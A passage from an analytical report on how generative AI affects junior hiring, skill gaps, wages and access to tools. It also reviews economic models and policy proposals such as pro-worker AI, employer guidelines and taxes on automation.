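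Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work and still found a 15-point gap. Neither result refutes the other, because one team measured how many young people firms employed and the other measured whom they hired. The explanations are also hard to separate because the same jobs can often be done either remotely or by AI. Tasks that someone can do alone at a computer, with written instructions, suit both.

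The data also have problems. Exposed and less exposed jobs had already diverged during the pandemic, though by November 2022 they had roughly returned to their earlier relative position. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample, which contains few very small firms, than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured AI's causal effect. The pattern by age and type of AI use makes AI a plausible cause of part of the gap, but nobody can yet say how large a part.

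### France and Canada

French data partly resemble the American data. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at about 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Contract terminations fell too, and firms that reported using AI intensively didn't differ significantly from others in total employment.

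When a firm hires fewer people and fewer people leave, its headcount can stay the same while getting a job there becomes much harder. An accounting office with ten staff that normally replaces two a year might now lose one and replace one. It still has ten people, but it hires half as many beginners. Total employment is therefore a poor measure of whether AI is affecting juniors.

Remote work complicates the French results as well. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 percent fall in junior hiring in office jobs, and adds that the more of a job people can do remotely, the easier it is to automate.

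Statistics Canada, by contrast, reported in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (January 2026) that employment had generally grown since November 2022, regardless of a job's exposure to AI. In November it found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). A weak economy could explain a decline in both high-exposure and low-exposure jobs more easily than AI could.

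Other Canadian evidence leaves more room for an effect of AI. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had increasing difficulty finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI compared with less exposed ones, while workers in both left or lost their jobs at similar rates. This matches the American and French pattern of slower hiring without more departures. But the Bank dates the rise in unemployment risk from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so AI can't have started it. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* found that employers were more likely to reduce junior roles because of AI.

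The results from different countries conflict less than the headlines suggest. None of these studies shows AI causing mass dismissals of young workers, but they disagree about whether hiring fell more in jobs more exposed to AI and, where it did, whether AI was the cause.

### Simple tasks as training

The work beginners do on simple tasks offsets part of the cost of training them. A new accounting clerk enters invoices while learning what a normal invoice looks like, which clients pay late and how to tell when something may be wrong. The firm accepts the clerk's mistakes because somebody has to enter the invoices anyway.

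Automation could undo that bargain. Suppose a firm pays a junior $50,000 a year for the first two years. The junior's simple work is worth $40,000 a year, and seniors spend $10,000 worth of time a year teaching, so the firm loses $20,000 a year. For the next three years, the junior's work is worth $80,000 a year and the salary is $65,000, so the firm gains $15,000 a year. Over the five years, the firm comes out $5,000 ahead.

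Suppose software can do the simple work for $10,000 a year. The junior's work in the first two years is then worth no more than that to the firm, which loses $50,000 a year instead of $20,000. Over five years, the firm has a net loss of $55,000. To restore its original profit, it would have to cut starting pay to $20,000, which few people could live on.

The firm will still need experienced staff in five years, but it can try to hire them from competitors. If every firm does that, nobody trains juniors, so a decision that makes sense for each firm can contribute to a shortage that hurts them all.

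Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism, in which AI automates the easily checked tasks that used to justify hiring beginners and makes experienced staff more productive. This fits their finding that employment grew among experienced workers in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. But they did not measure learning, and it will take years to see whether people who start work without the simple tasks become worse accountants or programmers.

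The loss of simple tasks may also matter less than the example suggests. Much of a junior's routine work teaches little after the first few weeks, and a firm could have beginners review the software's output or sit in on client meetings sooner. Both would cost money, though, because the beginner produces less while learning. If AI can also do the harder work within a few years, firms may need fewer experienced staff anyway.

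Young people who don't get hired may suffer lasting harm. *The Weakest Link*, on the Canadian youth labour market, notes that early jobs help people acquire skills, build networks and find work that suits them. It also cites extensive research finding that people who entered the labour market when demand was weak had lower earnings and employment for a long time. A graduate who can't find an office job during a recession can expect office hiring to recover afterwards, but that recovery is less certain if AI now does the tasks.

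### Telephone operators

The automation of the telephone exchange shows why it matters whether researchers follow the people who had the job or the people who came later. Almon Strowager, a nineteenth-century undertaker, suspected an operator of diverting his calls to her husband's rival business, and invented a switch that connected calls automatically. Goldfarb and colleagues recount that the operator's job, which had employed more than 200,000 Americans, virtually disappeared. The new tool went to callers, who could now dial for themselves, rather than to the operators whose task it automated.

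*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies how mechanical telephone switching affected women workers. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the American telephone network. Cities changed over at different times, so the paper compares young women's employment in places with and without the new switches. It also links individual operators' records from one census to the next.

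Women who reached working age after operator jobs were automated were about as likely to have a job as earlier generations, because growth in clerical and service jobs made up for the lost operator jobs. But ten years later, women who had already been operators were more likely than similar women to be in a lower-paid occupation or to have stopped working. Data on young women's overall employment would not have shown the operators' losses, because the later entrants' success offset them.

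Unlike the telephone operators, workers already in jobs exposed to AI have so far mostly kept them, while beginners find it harder to get hired. This may be partly because the switch to dialling removed most of an operator's work at once, whereas AI has usually taken over only some of a worker's tasks, and a firm can respond to that by hiring fewer people. If AI systems become able to do whole jobs, people already in work may fare more like the operators did.

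How well workers cope with the automation of their tasks will depend on more than whether they have an AI tool. Manning and Aguirre (2026) combine workers' exposure to AI with their capacity to adapt, to identify which groups and places might manage better if they lose jobs to AI, according to Brookings. An experienced accountant with savings and many contacts could probably find new work without ever having used a chatbot, while a secretary in a small town might not, even after using an excellent AI assistant at work.

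The young women who could no longer become operators also had other jobs open to them, because offices needed more clerks and typists. Clerical jobs are now among the most exposed to AI, so today's beginners will need openings to grow in some other kind of work.

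## Whether beginners or experts gain more from the same tool

Leaders and well-paid staff are more likely than other workers to have AI tools. If beginners gain more from these tools than experts do, leaving beginners out wastes a lot of potential output, and wider access would narrow the gap between the two groups. If experts gain more, leaving beginners out wastes less, and giving everyone the same tool would widen the gap.

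### Customer-support agents

The best-known evidence that beginners gain more comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a company that sells business software. An AI tool suggested replies, which the agents could edit or ignore. The tool used GPT-3, an early language model, and its developers had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to chats by top performers.

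The company couldn't give everyone the tool at once, because its budget was limited and only two people ran the training sessions. Agents on the same team therefore got it at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The researchers compared changes in the work of agents who had the tool with changes in the work of agents who didn't have it yet. Managers chose who went first, but results were similar for a small group picked at random for a pilot.

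On average, agents with the tool resolved 15 percent more problems an hour. The gains depended heavily on skill and experience:

| Agents | Change in problems resolved per hour |
|---|---|
| Least skilled fifth | +0.5 (36%) |
| Most skilled fifth | No significant change |
| Less than a month in the job | +0.7 |
| More than a year in the job | No change |

Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats and got slightly lower satisfaction scores when they used the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool distracted them, or that accepting an adequate reply was easier than writing a better one.

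Beginners also seem to have learned from the tool. When it was down, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, but they suggest that AI can replace some of the training beginners lose when their simple tasks are automated.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, with 5,940 agents who had less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, a randomly chosen half had a tool that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Customer ratings rose by 0.81 points on a five-point scale for the fifth of agents who had started with the lowest ratings, and fell by 0.28 for the fifth who had started with the highest.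 Customers of the top fifth also came back with the same problem slightly more often. The researchers think the tool led these agents to spend longer on other chats before returning to a waiting customer.

The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. Ratings over a few weeks are noisy, so the lowest-rated agents tend to improve and the highest-rated tend to slip even if nothing changes. Comparing them with control agents who started at the same level should remove this effect. But the estimated gain for the bottom fifth is about as large as their entire rise in ratings, which would mean that similar agents without the tool didn't improve at all, so some of the apparent levelling may be chance. Across all agents, the tool made no difference to how often customers came back, so higher ratings didn't mean more problems solved.

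### Supplying knowledge or requiring judgement

Other studies find that AI widens gaps. *Verified, not generated* (2026) proposes that AI narrows gaps when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack or when its output is reliably good, and that it widens gaps or does harm when users have to judge for themselves what to accept. For example, management consultants' performance became more equal when they used AI for tasks it could do well. On a task beyond its abilities, those with AI were less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

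An invented example shows how the same tool can help either beginners or experts more. Working alone, a clerk gets 50 percent of tax questions right and an accountant gets 90 percent. Each then starts from an AI draft instead. The clerk notices one in ten wrong drafts and the accountant nine in ten, and both correct every mistake they notice.

| | Right answers alone | If 80% of drafts are right | If 40% of drafts are right |
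|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 50% | 82% | 46% |
| Accountant | 90% | 98% | 94% |

A reliable tool helps the clerk much more than the accountant. An unreliable one helps the accountant a little and makes the clerk worse.

The ability to judge AI output is different from general ability. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to teach themselves a technical subject with or without AI. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained from AI. People who were good at getting useful answers from it, filtering them and checking them gained the most, while those who were bad at this gained little or did worse. Giving participants maps of the subject's main concepts made results more equal, so employers can provide some of this judgement through the way they set up the work.

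### Programmers and agents that do whole tasks

Early coding assistants mostly completed lines as the programmer typed. In experiments at three companies, less experienced developers used such a tool more and gained more from it, according to MIT Sloan. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports an average gain of 26 percent across the 4,867 developers, with little or none for senior developers who knew their code well. In a separate trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers working on their own projects took 19 percent longer with AI, although they thought it had made them faster. METR has since been unable to measure gains reliably, according to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*.

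Data from ordinary use suggest the opposite. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), researchers ran a program that detects AI-written code on more than 30 million code changes by 160,097 developers. Experienced developers became more productive as they used AI, while early-career developers showed no significant benefit. According to Corvinus University, the experienced group made 6.2 percent more code changes, even though AI wrote only 27 percent of their code, compared with 37 percent for newcomers. These developers chose how much to use AI, so the experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, but the data do show that heavy use doesn't guarantee a large gain.

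With newer coding agents, the programmer mainly plans the work and checks the result. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied what happened when the coding program Cursor made its agent the default. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6 percent more often, whereas less experienced developers had been more likely to accept autocomplete suggestions. Plushcap's *The productivity impact of coding agents* reports that experienced developers also wrote more plans before coding.

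Microsoft's engineers showed a similar difference when the company introduced coding agents in early 2026. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, compared with mid-level engineers, those one grade higher had about 22 percent higher odds of trying one of the agents, Copilot CLI, and juniors had 13 to 14 percent lower odds. Among those who tried it, senior engineers were about as likely as mid-level ones to keep using it. One developer doubted that juniors could use such tools as effectively, because they "don't know what they don't know".

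These results suggest that experience becomes more useful when AI does whole tasks, but they measure who tries agents and accepts their code, not who gains most. The advantage of experience may also shrink as AI becomes more accurate. If 99 percent of drafts in the tax example were right, the clerk would do almost as well as the accountant, and the firm would have less reason to employ either of them.

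### Why more output may not mean more pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on pay. Managers estimated that bonuses for meeting targets made up 20 to 40 percent of an agent's take-home pay, so faster agents may have earned more, at least until the company raised its targets.

Beginners can become much more productive without earning any more. With AI, the least skilled agents went from resolving about 1.4 problems an hour to 1.9. Suppose a company can hire as many beginners as it wants for $7 an hour, and an expert resolves 2.5 problems an hour with or without AI. Before AI, a beginner costs the company $5 per problem, so it would pay the expert up to $12.50 an hour. With AI, a beginner costs $3.68 per problem, so it would pay the expert at most $9.21 an hour. The beginner still earns $7 an hour, so the entire gain goes to the company or its customers.

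If beginners were scarce, companies would compete for them and their pay would rise. To predict pay, economists therefore have to model how firms and workers throughout the economy respond to the tool.

### AI that acts and AI that advises

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models an economy in which people differ in knowledge. A person's knowledge, z, is the share of problems they can solve alone, and each solved problem produces one unit of output. Someone who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person for help, but each question takes a fraction h of the helper's working time, whether or not the helper knows the solution.

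One expert can therefore support this many workers:

n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

Suppose h is 0.5, workers can solve half of their problems, and the expert can solve 90 percent. The expert can then support four workers, and the team solves 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 problems, compared with 4 × 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.9 if all five worked alone. People therefore sort themselves into "workers", who take on ordinary cases, and "solvers", who handle the exceptions. Ide and Talamàs call the ordinary cases routine work, although they can include problems that nobody could write rules for.

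They then add AI with a fixed level of knowledge and assume that firms can rent more copies of it than people have time to work with. The AI can give advice and, if it can act on its own, also do ordinary cases. The table shows pay at the two extremes, calculated from their formulas with h at 0.5 and knowledge spread evenly across the population.

| | Pay of the least knowledgeable person | Pay of the most knowledgeable person |
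|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| AI solves 42.5% of problems and acts on its own | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| AI solves 42.5% of problems and only advises | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| AI solves 85% of problems and acts on its own | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| AI solves 85% of problems and only advises | 0.85 | 1.24 |

AI that acts on its own benefits the most knowledgeable people because it handles routine work cheaply and leaves them only the exceptions. The least knowledgeable people have to compete with it, and they also get worse help because the best problem solvers move to supervising AI. If the AI knows enough, its advice outweighs these losses and they gain too. People who know exactly as much as the AI are always worse off.

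AI that can only give advice can't compete with workers for ordinary cases. There is more of it than anyone can use, so it costs nothing to rent, and the least knowledgeable workers keep the full value of its help. The most knowledgeable workers have to compete with its free advice.

Total output is higher when AI can act on its own, because copies that nobody has time to consult can still do useful work. Part of this output goes to whoever owns the computers.

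Ide and Talamàs use the model to reconcile two kinds of evidence. In studies where AI advises workers, such as the one on customer support, weaker workers gain most. But after ChatGPT's release, employers advertised fewer entry-level office jobs and more senior ones, as the model predicts if firms use AI as a basic worker. The results on coding agents also fit the model, but only loosely, because they don't measure pay.

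Ide and Talamàs assume in their model that there is always more work than people and machines can do. They find that without this assumption, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. And if AI could solve every problem, even the most knowledgeable people would earn less than before. Both possibilities become more relevant as AI improves.

### AI that makes tasks easier

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, add simplification to automation and augmentation as a third effect of AI. In their model, augmentation helps everyone equally. Simplification lowers the skill a task requires, which helps people who were underqualified for it.

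They rate skills and tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. From data on Americans' skills, jobs and pay, they estimate that being d levels short in one skill multiplies a worker's productivity at a task by e^(−0.044d²). The table shows what happens if AI lowers the requirement by one level, the most common change in their moderate scenario.

| Levels short before AI | Productivity before | Productivity after | Gain |
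|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 96% | 100% | 4% |
| 2 | 84% | 96% | 14% |
| 3 | 67% | 84% | 25% |

Workers can also change occupations in the model, so simplification lets people compete for jobs that used to be too hard for them. In the moderate scenario, average wages eventually rise by 28 percent, while the 90-10 wage ratio, which divides pay near the top of the distribution by pay near the bottom, falls by 24 percent. Pay rises most at the bottom and hardly at all for the top 1 percent.

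Inequality falls because of simplification and would rise slightly without it. But simplification also lowers average wages by 3 percent, because people build skills by doing tasks slightly beyond them and learn less from easier ones. Augmentation raises average wages by about 22 percent and automation by 8 percent.

The accounting clerk's prospects are worse than these averages suggest. Office and administrative work shrinks in the model, while construction and maintenance grow. A clerk might have to change occupation to share in the gains, and Althoff and Reichardt estimate that each change costs the equivalent of a 29 percent wage loss.

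Several assumptions carry these results:

- **AI's abilities.** Language models rated how far AI would automate, speed up and simplify each of 19,530 tasks. The ratings agree fairly well with expert judgements and experiments, but the experiments that Althoff and Reichardt cite for simplification mostly tested tools that advise. If supervising an agent takes more skill than doing the task, AI could raise skill requirements instead, and inequality might not fall.
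- **Savings from automation.** AI does automated tasks 27 percent more cheaply than people, a figure borrowed from earlier research. This accounts for most of automation's contribution to wages.
- **Employment and pay.** Nobody becomes unemployed, and competition between employers ensures that workers receive the full value of what they add.
- **Adoption.** Everyone whose work AI can improve uses it, at no cost.

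Althoff and Reichardt also estimated the effects without the last assumption. They inferred the cost of adopting AI from surveys of who used it at work in 2024, comparing people in the same occupation. The estimated cost is 28 percent of output for the quarter of workers who find learning hardest and 22 percent for the quarter who find it easiest. With these costs, the 90-10 ratio still falls by 15 percent, but average wages rise by only 0.3 percent.

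That enormous difference depends on why some people weren't using AI in 2024. Althoff and Reichardt treat low use as a sign that adoption takes a lot of time, training and reorganisation. But some of those workers had no suitable tool, or their employers restricted AI use. For them, the estimated cost of adoption partly reflects a lack of access, which an employer could fix for less than these figures imply.

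## Proposals for widening access and the dispute over steering AI towards augmentation

If clerks lack AI tools because their firm hasn't bought licences, the firm can buy them. Some economists think the problem starts earlier, when developers decide whether to build software that helps clerks or replaces them, and want governments to steer that decision towards augmentation. Others reply that nobody can sort technologies this way, because the same program may replace one worker and help another.

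### The Turing Trap

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if people couldn't tell its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that imitating people is a bad goal for AI research, partly because it weakens workers' bargaining power. Workers whom a firm can't do without can insist on a share of what it earns, but they lose that power once a machine can do the same work. A government could still tax the machine's owners and pay everyone else, but the recipients would be in a weak position if the owners later wanted to stop paying. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because people without power have no way to improve their situation. He compares it to free trade, where economists recommended that the losers be compensated, but the winners reneged once they had gained power.

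He also thinks augmentation creates more wealth. If the ancient Greeks had built machines that did all their work, from herding sheep to making pots, they would have had plenty of leisure and pottery, but none of the goods and services people have invented since.

Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the task is possible. Managers find it easier to swap a machine for a person than to redesign the business. Taxes add to the incentive to automate. If two firms each make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees generates payroll and income taxes that one with no employees doesn't. Brynjolfsson wants to remove or reverse such incentives, but he writes that "the solution is not to slow down technology".

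The essay cites 2018 research that examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. AI can now do far more, which weakens the essay's claim that whole jobs are very hard to automate but makes its argument about bargaining power more pressing.

### Whose task the machine takes over

In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply that automating one person's task can augment someone else. In their model, a job combines a task that requires a rare skill with one that most people can do. Taxi drivers, for example, used to need both the common skill of driving and the rare skill of knowing the streets, which London drivers typically spent three or four years memorising.

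Suppose a driver who knows the city earns $100 a day, while people who can only drive earn $60 elsewhere. These figures are invented but fit the model. If navigation software finds the route, anyone can spend the whole day driving. That would produce $200 worth of trips, but 30 percent is lost because a driver and a program work together less smoothly than one person doing both tasks. The software costs 40 percent of the remaining $140, which leaves $84.

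| | Daily pay before | Daily pay after |
|---|---|---|
| Driver who knew the city | $100 | $84 |
| Each of two people who could only drive | $60 | $84 |
| All three together | $220 | $252 |

Total pay rises and inequality falls, which the paper calls a Turing Transformation. If everyone already knew the city, the software wouldn't be worth buying at this price, but firms could still hold down pay by threatening to buy it.

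The newcomers gain only if they receive the full $84. If plenty of people would drive for $60, or one company controlled the software, someone else could keep the other $24. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb acknowledge that the owners of AI may have enough market power to leave even the people most likely to gain no better off.

Their other examples follow the same pattern. AI that diagnoses illness could reduce the value of doctors' main skill but allow some of America's 3 million registered nurses to do more. Translation software raised eBay sellers' exports by 17.5 percent, although it is probably bad for translators. A British landscaper who wrote poorly used AI to turn a clumsy message to a client into a polite letter.

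The customer-support tool is an awkward case for Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the study of it. By his definition it looks like automation, because it copies what skilled agents already do, yet the weakest agents gained most. Personal computers and the internet count as augmentation because they gave people new abilities, but *The Turing Transformation* argues that they mainly helped well-educated workers and hollowed out the middle of the pay scale.

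### Whether this helps the worker who loses the task

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb say that taxi drivers' wages fell. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) report that taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States earned 67 percent of the average income from work in 2000 and 55 percent in 2018. The main text says the number of drivers rose by around 60 percent, but the counts in an endnote (288,971 and 780,371) imply a rise of 170 percent. Either way, many of the 2018 drivers were newcomers, so the averages don't measure how much someone who was already driving in 2000 lost.

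The reply is therefore a good argument about workers as a group and a good reason to distrust the labels "automation" and "augmentation", but it offers little to the person whose skill has lost its value. It is most convincing when that person was well paid. *The Turing Transformation* recommends building machines that copy the skills behind unusually high incomes, so that more people can benefit from them.

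That is almost the opposite of the usual argument for automation, in which machines take the simple tasks. Many people can already do data entry, so automating it doesn't qualify anyone for a better job. An AI that supplied an accountant's knowledge of tax law might do more for a clerk. The gain could still be temporary, since people who became drivers thanks to navigation software now face competition from driverless cars.

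### Pro-worker AI

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson have long shared Brynjolfsson's concern, but they no longer treat augmentation as good enough. In 2023 they noted that generative AI tools automate and augment at once, by writing a first draft and leaving the worker to judge it, as VoxEU's *How AI can become pro-worker* explains. Their 2026 paper defines pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. It distinguishes five types:

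| What the technology does | Example | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes workers faster at their existing tasks | Electric cable stripper | Depends on how far prices fall |
| Improves an existing machine | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Depends on how far prices fall |
| Takes over a task | Robot that installs cables | No |
| Lets less expert workers do an expert task | Blood-oxygen meter | Newcomers gain, existing experts may lose |
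| Creates tasks that need new expertise | Fibre-optic networks | Yes |

Giving an accounting clerk a faster way to write letters belongs in the first row, so it might or might not help the clerk.

The clearest success in the paper comes from a Chinese delivery platform. Couriers have to phone customers to get into buildings, and those with hearing impairments received worse reviews. In 2024 the platform added a tool that converts between speech and text. The gap in reviews closed, and these couriers then outperformed their colleagues. A maintenance assistant from the electrical company Schneider Electric reportedly halved the time engineers spend on reports, but Acemoglu and colleagues have no data on its effect on wages.

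New tasks may also go to people other than those who lost the old ones. From 1940 to 1980, new kinds of work appeared in much the same occupations as existing work. After 1980, automation displaced many people in production and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required a degree.

Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI?*, finds a contradiction in the definition. Expertise commands high pay because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people an ability tends to lower the pay for it. Universal education made reading and writing less scarce in the same way, but nobody calls it anti-worker. He also says that the paper he is criticizing doesn't clearly identify the market failure, and that it ends with a "laundry list" of policies its authors would have liked anyway.

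The point about education is hard to answer. The complaint about markets is less fair, because the paper cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that well-paid tasks have been automated, which can benefit managers and shareholders even if output falls. The paper does not measure how much pro-worker AI is missing. Acemoglu and colleagues say that no authoritative estimates exist, and they rely on anecdotes.

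The paper also argues that AI will often be more useful as a collaborator, because an automated system must be nearly flawless, whereas a stethoscope helps a doctor without being perfect. This argument was stronger when AI made more mistakes. A developer's good intentions also don't determine how employers will use a product. The paper compares an assistant that coaches cleaners with disabilities to an app that Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers, and guesses that both use much the same technology.

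### A checklist for employers

An employer doesn't need to settle this dispute to ask what a particular system will do to its staff. Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* (2023) lists ten signs that a system may help workers and eighteen that it may harm them, followed by recommended practices. Higher productivity counts as a good sign, with three warnings:

- It can deepen inequality if the tool helps better-paid workers more.
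- It can displace workers even if it helps everyone equally, unless cheaper or better products lead customers to buy enough extra.
- It can make jobs worse if the gain comes from pushing people to work harder.

The accounting clerk's case raises several of the risks. Under the guidelines, a system warrants attention if it eliminates more than 10 percent of a job's tasks, weighted by their importance to the final output. Data entry accounts for $80 of the $320 the clerk produces in a day, or 25 percent. A full day of advising may also be more tiring, and the firm may lose the simple work on which it trains beginners.

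Good signs don't cancel out bad ones, so the firm should plan a remedy for each risk, starting with the most severe, and reconsider if it can't find one. This protects the clerk from a manager who points to the company's total gain, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two systems that both have risks.

Another item is whether workers' share of revenue will at least stay constant, with a fall treated as a very strong sign of harm. That test can mislead, since automating two tasks in the earlier four-task illustration tripled the worker's income while cutting the worker's share of output from 100 to 75 percent. No single item covers whether the people losing tasks will get the tools, although the guidelines tell firms to document who gains and who loses.

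### Tools and paid training

The most direct measure is to give everyone whose tasks the firm automates an AI tool and paid time to learn it. This provides a licence, permission and knowledge, which are three of the conditions for access. Danish employers narrowed the gaps in chatbot use by investing in it, but optional instructions appealed more to men than to women. Training everyone affected during working hours therefore seems likely to work better than sending them a link to a course.

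Learning to use an AI tool will often cost more than the licence. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, while a week's training for a clerk who earns $25 an hour costs $1,000 in wages alone. Brynjolfsson cites an estimate that a company may need to spend nine dollars on skills and other intangible investments for each dollar it spends on machine learning.

Firms also hesitate to train workers because they can then leave for a competitor, and workers often can't afford to pay for training themselves. He therefore wants governments to provide or subsidise training. This addresses the gap in incentives, but a clerk who learns to use an AI assistant still needs someone to employ them as an adviser.

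### Redesigned jobs and shared gains

Giving the clerk more clients, or changing a clinic's timetable, addresses premise 4, that freed time goes to more valuable work. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes a quality inspector at Hyundai who now mainly interprets defects that AI has flagged instead of doing the whole visual check. It also gives the example of retraining sanitation workers as robot operators. These cases show that employers can rebuild a job around the tasks the machine doesn't do, but they don't show whether pay rose or how many of the original workers stayed.

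The firm has to decide on pay separately, because making better use of the clerk's time doesn't ensure that the clerk shares in the gain. Partnership on AI suggests higher wages, more paid leave or a shorter week for the same pay. If automation and extra advising bring in $240 a day and the software costs $40, the firm could give the clerk $50 of the remaining $200 and keep $150. Korean workers who saved time reported slightly higher job satisfaction, so some would probably choose the leave.

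However, if clients want no more advice, a firm has no gain to share. A shorter week at full pay leaves it with the same wage bill plus the cost of the software. It may accept that to keep good staff, but a competitor that dismisses half its clerks will have lower costs.

### Consulting workers

Workers often know which tasks could be automated without making their jobs worse. Partnership on AI's research found that frontline workers welcomed help with their main tasks and the automation of minor ones, but were less satisfied with their jobs when their main tasks were automated. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, Hollywood screenwriters similarly welcomed word processors, which saved time, but resisted AI that could write the stories, including through a long strike in 2023.

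The guidelines recommend that workers help choose and introduce systems and have real power to stop a project that would cause unacceptable harm. Consulting staff could improve access at several stages at once, since they can explain which tool they need and why they aren't using the current one. In Europe, use of AI rose more with exposure to it among workers who had a say in decisions, though this is only a correlation.

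Consultation could also cover who owns what AI tools learn from workers. The top agents whose chats helped train the customer-support tool gained almost nothing from it. Acemoglu and colleagues want the law to give workers more control over such uses of their expertise.

The drawbacks are delay and the risk that existing staff protect themselves at the expense of others. A team of accountants might approve software that removes the need to hire beginners. The guidelines are meant to prevent this by including potential workers among those affected, but a firm can't easily consult people it hasn't hired.

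### Taxing labour, capital and automation

Tax changes would address the employer's original choice between a person and a machine. According to MIT Sloan, the first item on Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's 2023 list of federal policies was to tax employing workers and owning equipment or algorithms at the same rate. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimate that labour faced an average tax rate of about 25 percent, compared with about 5 percent for capital in the 2000s and 2010s. In their model, the best combination of taxes would raise employment by 4.02 percent and labour's share of income by 0.78 percentage points. More modest reforms would raise employment by 1.14 to 1.96 percent and work better with an extra tax on automation.

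The case for that extra tax depends on the least useful automation, which displaces people while saving firms very little. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) instead argues for a tax because dismissed workers buy less from every firm. Suppose that automating a task reduces spending by $100, spread evenly over ten firms. The firm that automates loses $10 and its rivals lose $90, so the paper would set the tax at $90. The firm would still automate a task if doing so saved it $300, but not if it saved only $50.

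The main objection is that such a tax would slow productivity growth. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* says that treating self-checkout as pure displacement ignores the productive work it frees workers to do. This is premise 4 again, which holds in some shops but not others. Michel predicts in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that heavy taxes on AI would send investment abroad and leave fewer Americans using tools that make them productive.

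A small tax on each task would mostly stop projects with small benefits, so the immediate loss of output should be limited. The long-run loss could be larger if firms learn to make better uses of AI from early, barely profitable ones. Research summarised in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) supports a tax on robots while displaced workers can't yet move to other work, but one of the studies favours subsidies when automation is new and a tax only later. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider manual jobs.

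Taxing automation also requires defining it, and a tax office would struggle to decide whether a spreadsheet feature that saves a clerk ten minutes has automated a task. South Korea's so-called robot tax avoided this problem by working through a tax credit for investment in automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an evaluation suggesting that the policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs, but adds that other researchers still doubt whether governments can define and administer such taxes.

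The United States moved in the opposite direction in 2025. Its reconciliation act permanently allows firms to deduct the full cost of equipment and software immediately, although the 2020 paper had focused on reducing this kind of deduction, as Brookings' *Does the U.S. tax code favor automation?* explains. Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates how much of the return on a new corporate investment goes in tax over its lifetime:

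| Investment | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Prepackaged software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Skills specific to the firm | 1.9% | 1.8% |

The act ended the tax system's preference for investing in staff skills over buying software. The same software could assist an accountant or replace a clerk, and the act treats both uses alike. The Congressional Research Service expects the new deductions to raise business investment by only about 1.4 percent, so the effect on jobs may be small either way.

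### Public provision of tools

Governments can pay for tools where employers or workers can't. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend starting with health care and education, because public money already covers 43 percent of American health spending and 92 percent of spending on schools. They point out that after a 2009 law introduced payments for hospitals that adopted electronic health records and penalties for those that didn't, the share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent in less than a decade. Another programme subsidises internet connections for schools, and by 2021, 95 percent of public-school classrooms had wifi.

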